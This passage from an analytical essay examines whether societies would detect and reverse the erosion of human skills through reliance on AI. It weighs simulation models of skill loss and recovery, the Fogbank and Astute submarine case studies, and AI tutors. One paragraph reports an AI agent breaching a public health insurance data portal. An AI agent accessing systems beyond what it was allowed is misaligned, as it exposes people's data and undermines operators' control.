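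He expects the same with AI, and expects it to vary by place. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to adopt AI at the same speed or in the same way. If enough people believe that a much more powerful AI is close, their reaction could also change its development before it arrives. Jedlička calls such a break the "social singularity", and it would mean that fear of a disaster had led to a correction before one happened.

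His description of the two papers is somewhat unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation at length but conclude that both would probably be too weak. A state with AI-run surveillance and security forces could stop unrest before it became effective. Limits on AI would cost money, so companies would look for ways around them, and countries that held back would fall behind others. Asking the state to protect people from the economic effects could also leave them more dependent on it.

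A stronger reply is that people are unlikely to resist a loss they have not noticed. The textile workers still had their skills and were angry that nobody would pay for them, and the screenwriters were defending their jobs and pay. Skill loss usually comes with something people want, such as an easier day or a better mark, and they may not know it is happening. The Turkish students and the American pilots, for example, had misjudged their own ability.

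Resistance to job losses might preserve skills as a side effect. If a union wins a rule that people must write the scripts, for example, writers keep practising. Differences between countries may help even more, because a country that adopts AI slowly keeps people who can work without it and gives researchers a comparison group. Both make it less likely that skill would disappear everywhere at once, but a hospital or an accounting firm in a fast-adopting country might still fail to correct its own decline.

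Jedlička also concedes that we can't assume societies will always correct themselves just because those that survived did so in the past, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. Since a lost skill may be impossible to recover past a certain point, a revolt after twenty years could stop the spread of AI, but by then too few people might be able to do the work.

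### The reaction so far

In surveys, 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills to AI, though these figures don't measure how much skill anyone has lost. By contrast, most people affected by leaded petrol had no idea that they were at risk. Nurses and doctors also have professional bodies that could set requirements for practice without waiting for a legislature.

Governments have responded more visibly to discrete events. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in Information Age. The breach was easy to condemn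 despite doing little damage, because it had a date, came from a known company's agent and affected a public service.

Rules prompted by such a breach would probably concern what AI agents may access and how quickly companies must report failures. They could prevent a serious attack without helping a nurse who no longer trusts her own judgement. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that visible crises can make slow problems worse by using up the money and experts needed for prevention. Its evidence is a simulation, which illustrates the idea but does not show that it happens. The risk is plausible for a small regulator, whose staff cannot investigate a breach and design a survey of professional skills in the same month.

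No law or binding professional rule adopted in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been a response to AI eroding skills. The EU's duty to support AI literacy does not cover people's ability to work without AI. Even the FAA's call for more manual flying was only advice, and it came after accidents.

The lack of a rule is only weak evidence that medicine has no way to correct a slow loss of skill. The Polish colonoscopy study appeared in 2025, and the larger Norwegian trial that followed found no lasting loss, so a regulator could reasonably wait for better data. It would be much more worrying if several good studies found that doctors were losing an essential skill and medical authorities still made no rule.

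However, waiting also has drawbacks. Fourteen years passed between Doll and Hill's first paper and the Surgeon General's report. At that pace, an official conclusion about the Polish result would come in 2039, when students who entered medical school in 2025 would be experienced doctors who were teaching others.

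## Whether lost skill can be rebuilt

Whether 2039 would be too late depends on how fast the doctors' skill fades and how hard it is to restore. According to premise 5, a skill can pass its recovery threshold before anyone corrects the loss. Two mathematical models published in 2026 describe how this could happen. The United States and Britain also provide some historical evidence, since each has had to rebuild an industrial skill that faded without an accident.

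### How long a correction can wait

A correction comes in time only if

response delay < time from the start of the decline to the recovery threshold

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a skill halves every four years once people stop practising, and that recovery becomes impractical when only a third of it is left. The share left after *t* years is

S = (1/2)^(t/4)

which falls to one third after 4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3 years. A response that took ten years, as the American rule on stall training did after the Colgan crash, would arrive when only 18% of the skill was left. If the skill halved every eight years instead, the threshold would be almost 13 years away and the same response would be in time.

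In the four-year example, if three years pass before someone measures the decline, only about three more remain to investigate, agree on a remedy and put it into force.

The formula suits one person's fading ability better than a whole profession's, because a profession also loses skill as people retire. If careers last 40 years, ages are evenly spread and no newcomer learns the skill, half the people who have it will still be working after 20 years and none after 40. Those still working may remain excellent, but once nobody is left who can teach the skill, it becomes much harder to recover. For a profession, the threshold may therefore depend more on how many people can still teach the skill than on average skill.

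### Why people may not go back to working without AI

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members can work with or without AI. In the simplest version, a person working without AI earns a payoff equal to her skill, *s*, which runs from 0 to 1. A person using AI earns a payoff of *b*, regardless of her skill. If *b* is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60% as much as a full expert's work without AI.

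Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI:

ds/dt = λ_H (1 − s) without AI

ds/dt = −λ_A s with AI

Here *λ_H* is the rate of relearning and *λ_A* is the rate of forgetting. In the main example both are 0.2 per unit of time, and people reconsider how they work about once per unit. If the unit were a week, for illustration, skills would take about five weeks to adapt.

When a person reconsiders, she looks at a randomly chosen peer. If the peer works the other way, she copies the peer with probability

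P = 1/2 + 0.4 × (peer's payoff − her own payoff)

Suppose that *b* is 0.6 and an AI user meets a full expert, whose payoff is 1. The AI user has a 66% chance of giving up AI. But she copies the expert's way of working without gaining his skill. If her own skill has faded to zero, her payoff is now 0, and when she next compares herself with an AI user, she has a 74% chance of going back to AI.

This difference between copying a habit and acquiring a skill produces two thresholds. In a population of experts everyone earns 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is above 1. If nobody ever lost skill, people would return to independent work as soon as *b* fell below 1 again. With skill loss, anyone who gives up AI starts with skill near zero and improves only for as long as she keeps working without it. Others copy her only if her average skill over that time is greater than *b*. In the main example, this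 happens only when *b* is below 0.32.

When *b* is between 0.32 and 1, the population is bistable, meaning that it can settle with everyone working independently or everyone relying on AI, depending on what happened before. At *b* = 0.6, people who all rely on AI earn 0.6 each, although they would earn 1 each if they had all kept their skills. Anyone who gave up AI while the others kept using it would be worse off at first.

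The rate of forgetting affects neither threshold, because a person who has relied on AI for long enough has no skill left, however quickly she lost it. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the lower threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so AI does not have to become as unattractive before people return to working without it. Keeping people at independent work for longer before they reconsider has a similar effect, which suggests that a retraining programme should not let participants drop out in the first difficult weeks.

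### How a short advantage can have a lasting effect

A population can get stuck with AI even if AI is better than experts only briefly. To show this, Lambiotte added a 2% chance that a person who reconsiders picks a way of working at random, so that each always has a few followers. He started with a mostly independent population at *b* = 0.6, raised *b* to 1.2 for a while, then returned it to 0.6.

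After 15 units of time at the higher level, the population returned to independent work in all 20 simulations. After 16 units, it stayed with AI in 30% of them, and after 17 units, it stayed with AI in all of them. If a unit is a week, that is about four months. When people forgot at a quarter of the original speed, the advantage had to last about 37 units before the population stayed with AI. Slower forgetting therefore gives people more time to return, but it does not make returning easier once the skill has gone.

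He gives low prices as one example of a temporary advantage. An AI company that sold its product below cost for long enough could make customers dependent and then raise the price. Economists study switching costs, which keep customers with a supplier because leaving is expensive. Here customers pay nothing to start, and leaving becomes more expensive as their skills fade.

The model also has a surprising result about average skill. Consider two populations of 100 people, each with 70 AI users and 60 people who have full skill. The other 40 have none, and *b* is 0.6. The results imply opposite outcomes:

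| | Skilled people among the 30 who work without AI | Skilled people among the 70 AI users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 30 | 30 | Everyone returns to independent work |
| Population B | 12 | 48 | Everyone ends up using AI |

In Population A, anyone who looks at a peer working without AI sees good results. In Population B, most of the people working without AI do badly, so AI looks attractive, and the 48 skilled AI users lose their ability before they need it. Skill affects the outcome about three times as much when the person who has it works without AI as when that person uses AI.

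A professional body that tested all its members without AI would get the same average score from both populations. It would also need to ask who still practised without AI, because a high average could come mostly from members who had recently switched to AI and whose skill was about to fade.

Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so the figures of 0.32 and four months are illustrations, not forecasts. Frigerio and colleagues independently developed a closely related model that also has two stable states, but the two models rest on similar assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence for either. The people in Lambiotte's model are identical and consider only what they and their peers earn now, whereas a hospital can plan ahead, pay for retraining and accept slower work for a few months.

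The simple version also assumes that skill is useless to a person who has AI, but in many jobs an expert gets more out of AI than a beginner does. When a fuller version of the model let skilled users earn more from AI, the range of *b* in which a population could get stuck narrowed from 0.24 to 0.05.

In the model, an individual can always relearn. Anyone who gives up AI regains half of full skill in about 3.5 units of time, even starting from zero. People get stuck at low skill because each decides alone whether to practise, and an employer or professional body could get them out by making everyone practise together. If the AI disappeared, *b* would fall to zero and people would return to practising without any rule requiring it. The damage would then come from poor work while they relearned, which could be serious in a hospital even if it lasted only weeks.

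### A claimed collapse as AI nears human ability

The March 2026 model by Park and colleagues makes recovery harder, because they assume that people need some skill in order to learn more. Their equation for average human skill, *H*, is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

*D* is the share of tasks people delegate to AI, *α* is the speed of learning, and *β* is the speed of forgetting. The number *ε*, set at 0.01, lets people begin learning from nothing, for instance through teaching. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds human skill, and when other people are delegating.

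They simulated 100 people at 50 levels of AI capability (*K*). Average skill ended above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.594 when *K* was 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Skill fell most steeply at a *K* of about 0.85, which they call a critical threshold. Under other settings, the threshold was between about 0.82 and 0.92.

They estimate *K* by dividing an AI model's scores on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by human experts' scores. On this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, so AI would have passed the threshold more than three years ago. Their model could still be right, because the researchers never say how long one step of their simulation lasts, so nobody can tell when the collapse should have appeared. That also makes the threshold hard to test.

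The threshold also depends on the simulated people's starting skill. They begin at about 0.8, so any AI with a capability above 0.8 is better than most of them from the outset. When the researchers instead solved their equations for a population that started at 0.95 and delegated almost nothing, skill stayed close to 1 for every *K* below 1. The researchers attribute the earlier collapse in the simulations to random variation between people. That may be part of the explanation, but a profession of strong experts would apparently be much safer than the figure of 0.85 suggests.

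### What the model's data can support

Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget from one published result in each of four fields. The last column of the table converts their estimates into the time skill would take to halve.

| Field | Result they used | Loss of skill they assumed | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | AI users scored 17% below a control group | 17% in 4 sessions | 15 sessions |
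| Colonoscopy | Detection without AI fell by about a fifth | 21% in 12 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Navigation | GPS use correlated with declining spatial memory | 30% in 3 years | Almost 6 years |
| Flying | 38% of pilots failed basic tests of awareness | 38% in 20 years | 29 years |

An equation with one adjustable number can match any single result exactly, so these matches are not evidence that the equation is right. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their threshold as a hypothesis.

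The results also do not measure the size of the skill loss, which is the quantity used in the model. A 38% failure rate need not mean that the average pilot lost 38% of his skill, because a small decline could have made many pilots fail if most had once been just above the pass mark. The researchers defend their reading by arguing that nearly all the pilots would once have passed, but even then the failure rate depends on where the examiner set the mark. A correlation with GPS use does not by itself show how much skill was lost. The students had learned less than the control group, which is not evidence that they forgot anything.

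If the halving times were right, a ten-year response would come far too late to meet the timing condition for colonoscopy, where a third of the skill would be left after about 13 months, but would easily meet it for flying, where the same loss would take 46 years. The larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss among colonoscopists, so the 13-month estimate is probably much too short. Still, skills could plausibly differ this widely in how long they last, and if they do, a single national timetable for checking them would make little sense.

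In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) find a similar gap in the evidence for a third model, by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. In that model, people who work through problems themselves add to a shared stock of knowledge, and good answers from AI give them less reason to do that work. The stock collapses only if people sharply reduce their own effort as AI improves. The economists did not estimate how sharply people reduce it, and some people may put the effort they save into harder problems.

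### Checking the claim that recovery would take centuries

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated its work for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their own equation does not support this. If people stop using AI, *D* is zero and the equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Solving it gives the time to get from no skill to half of full skill:

t = ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 4.6/α

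With the paper's value of 0.05 for *α*, that is about 92 steps. The supplementary material gives about 2,000 steps, which equals 1/(αε). That figure reflects the very slow learning at the start, but learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere, the paper reports a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which the equation gives for a population that starts with 1% of full skill.

The same settings provide a direct check on the figure of centuries. If a decade of complete delegation reduced skill to 1% of its original level, then under the equation it would recover to 50% in about five years without AI.

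Recovery is faster still if people start earlier. A population with a third of its skill left gets back to half in about 14 steps, compared with 92 steps when starting from none. This model has no sharp deadline after which recovery fails, but every delay makes recovery slower, and the last part of the decline adds the most time.

Two conditions could still prevent recovery. First, people might keep delegating everything, so nobody practises and skill stays at zero. The same problem arises in Lambiotte's model, and fixing it requires a decision to practise, not a way to reverse permanent damage. Second, *ε* could shrink, although the researchers treat it as constant. It represents the schools, documents and training that let a beginner start. If *ε* were ten times smaller, recovery to half would take about 138 steps. If the last teachers and records disappeared and *ε* fell to zero, recovery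 from zero skill would never begin.

### Why unreliable AI preserves more skill

Park and colleagues also ran simulations in which the AI was unavailable at random. At an AI capability of 0.9, average skill ended at 0.127 if the AI never failed, 0.208 if it was unavailable 12% of the time and 0.346 if it was unavailable 25% of the time. Each failure forced everyone to practise. The researchers call this benefit from disorder "antifragility".

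The direction of the result is probably right, since the model assumes that practice builds skill. Its size depends on the settings, and the simulation leaves out any harm the failures would cause. Even the best of these figures is less than half the starting level of 0.8.

An employer could get the benefit more safely by scheduling work without AI at times when colleagues can help. But if the model is right, this practice would have to take a lot of time. At the same AI capability, people in the model had to do 40% of their tasks without AI to end with slightly more than half of full skill.

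The researchers also considered the possibility that people use the time AI saves to get better at another skill. In that case, total skill rose slightly when AI was good at only one of the two skills, but both skills collapsed when it was good at both.

### Relearning how to make a warhead material

In the 1980s the United States made a classified material called Fogbank for its submarine-launched W76 nuclear warhead. It later dismantled the factory, keeping only a small pilot plant. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what happened when the country needed Fogbank again.

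In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76. Its planners identified Fogbank as one of the greatest risks, because the agency had kept few records of how to make it and almost all the experts had retired or left. The planners found this gap by listing what they would need and checking whether they still had it, not because anything had gone wrong with a warhead.

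The agency then made a sensible plan to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of trial production, use the pilot plant to relearn the process in the meantime, and look into a substitute material. It carried out none of these steps fully. The factory opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the agency moved the money to other programmes, and resumed in 2004. The agency dropped the substitute at first because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, it had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

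In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. Despite an emergency effort, it delivered the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. According to GAO, the problems added $69 million to the cost: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

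TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explains why the new batches failed. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their product was purer than the original, and the warhead needed the old level of impurity. They had to change the process to restore the impurity. The agency recertified the process in 2008, eight years after deciding to restart production.

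The new staff had apparently followed the records and still missed something essential. The original workers may not have known that the impurity mattered either, since their process already supplied it. People can be skilled at work they can't fully explain, and they may not discover what they left out of the records until someone else tries to repeat it.

The agency disputes that it lost the knowledge. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it says that it had to rebuild a complex factory from scratch, that retirements made this harder, and that the new material is at least as good as the old. A writer for the center argued that the audit blamed poor planning and management at least as much as a lack of trained staff. The factory's one-year delay supports that view, because it almost exactly matches the warhead's delay.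 So the $69 million reflects more than the cost of forgetting. Better managers might have relearned the process on time if they had taken the loss of knowledge seriously.

### Designing submarines after a gap of almost 20 years

Britain had a larger problem with its Astute class of nuclear-powered submarines. RAND, an American research organisation, studied the programme for the Ministry of Defence in 2011. When the ministry signed the contract in March 1997, almost 20 years had passed since British engineers designed the previous class, the Vanguard. Employment at the shipyard in Barrow-in-Furness had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and many experienced designers had retired or changed careers.

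The yard had filled the gap by building surface ships. That kept some people employed, but a simple surface ship is very different from a densely packed nuclear submarine. The ships also competed with the Astute for the remaining designers. A profession that hopes to preserve a skill through related work could make the same mistake. For example, reviewing AI-written code may not preserve a programmer's ability to design a complex system herself.

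The government had also lost the ability to see what was going wrong. It had handed responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, and cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four. Nobody had a full plan to measure progress against. The problems came to light in August 2002, more than five years after the contract, when the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

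In 2003 the ministry turned to the American submarine builder Electric Boat, which had kept designing submarines while Britain had stopped. About 100 of its designers and managers helped, a dozen of them in Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard better ways to assemble a submarine in sections. One of them eventually ran the project at the yard.

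HMS *Astute* entered the navy in August 2010. According to the 2009 estimate, the submarine was 57 months late and the contract price had risen by £1.35 billion, or 53%.

As with Fogbank, loss of skill was only one cause. RAND also cites the badly planned transfer of responsibility, repeated changes of ownership at the yard, higher inflation than expected and trouble with new software. But several of these causes are connected. A government with more experienced staff would probably have noticed sooner that the contractor lacked the expertise for the job. RAND criticises Britain for failing to estimate what restarting submarine design would cost, but does not conclude that the country should have kept designing submarines without a break.

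The recovery is still incomplete. Scott reports in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* that only five of the seven Astute submarines had left the yard by February 2026, almost 29 years after the contract, and that the programme had cost more than £12 billion. Lost skill does not explain every delay, since a fire in 2024 made the last submarine's delivery date uncertain. Britain now plans to build a successor every 18 months. Lord Case, who chairs the body overseeing Barrow's regeneration, told members of Parliament that this was "a very demanding target", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

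### What made recovery possible

Both countries discovered their loss when they needed the skill again, not through an accident. This is another exception to the idea that only a disaster reveals a decline. The Americans had the better warning because they checked before production began, while the British learned of the problem from a failing project. Both countries responded after most of the skill had gone, and both recovered it.

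This is evidence against the strongest form of premise 5. A determined government can restore a skill even after it has faded for a decade or two and most of its practitioners have left. But doing so may take eight years or more, even for a small workforce with a clear goal.

The two cases may also make recovery look easier than it usually is. They are well known partly because the projects eventually succeeded. Both governments wanted the result badly enough to keep paying, while an accounting firm or a small hospital would have given up much sooner. Both navies could also keep older equipment in service while they waited, but patients who need a diagnosis cannot wait eight years for doctors to relearn how to make one.

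Britain probably got its most important help from experts elsewhere who had never stopped doing the work. AccComp's accountants could similarly turn to the software company's consultants. If hospitals in every country came to depend on AI at about the same time, there might be no equivalent of Electric Boat. To guard against this, a country could pay some hospitals to keep working without AI and ask them to train others.

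For Fogbank, the records and the pilot plant mattered more. The new staff started from the process in the records and used the pilot plant to learn which techniques affected quality. Records alone would have helped less in Barrow, because the yard's craftsmen had traditionally worked from drawings with little detail and used their experience to decide how to build from them. The old documents therefore left out much of what the craftsmen knew.

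Weapons laboratories now treat this as a distinct problem. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted a magazine issue to how it preserves and passes on knowledge about nuclear weapons.

AI could make such records scarcer in other fields. A study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of the reasoning programmers would have posted there may now be in private conversations with chatbots. AI companies may still hold those conversations, but a profession could not count on access to them.

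### Whether AI tutors could replace the missing experts

An AI that has learned from a profession's books, records and past cases could teach beginners after the human experts have gone. Such teaching would increase *λ_H* in Lambiotte's model, which makes a return to independent work easier. It would also increase *ε* in Park and colleagues' model, where raising *ε* from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 steps to 28.

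The trial in which ChatGPT's hints worked about as well as human tutors' gives some reason for hope. But the trial covered mathematics, which is thoroughly documented, and many people could have spotted a bad hint. Rebuilding a lost skill is harder. A tutor trained only on the Fogbank records might have taught a process that made a purer but useless product. A capable AI might also have helped find the missing impurity, for instance by comparing measurements of old and new batches, but it would still have needed old samples or data and a plant in which to test its suggestion.

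The Astute submarine programme shows the risk of relying on a new tool to make up for missing people. The ministry expected three-dimensional design software to save many hours of work. The software raised costs instead, because it needed extensive changes before it could be used to design a submarine, and few British designers knew how to use such tools. Today's AI is far more adaptable and may need less help from experts to become useful, but somebody would still have to judge whether a novice it had trained was safe to work alone.

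How much a tutor helps also depends on why people need the skill. If they need it because their AI system has failed, a tutor that runs on the same system has failed too. If they need it to check an AI's work, a tutor built on the same model may teach them to accept its mistakes. If the AI is still working and can do the task, students may just ask it for the answer, as some of the Turkish students did.

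A profession could avoid some of these problems by building the tutor while its experts are still working. The experts could correct the tutor's mistakes, supply what the records leave out and test whether the novices it trains can manage without it. The profession would also need a copy it could run without the original supplier, and it should test that copy before an emergency.
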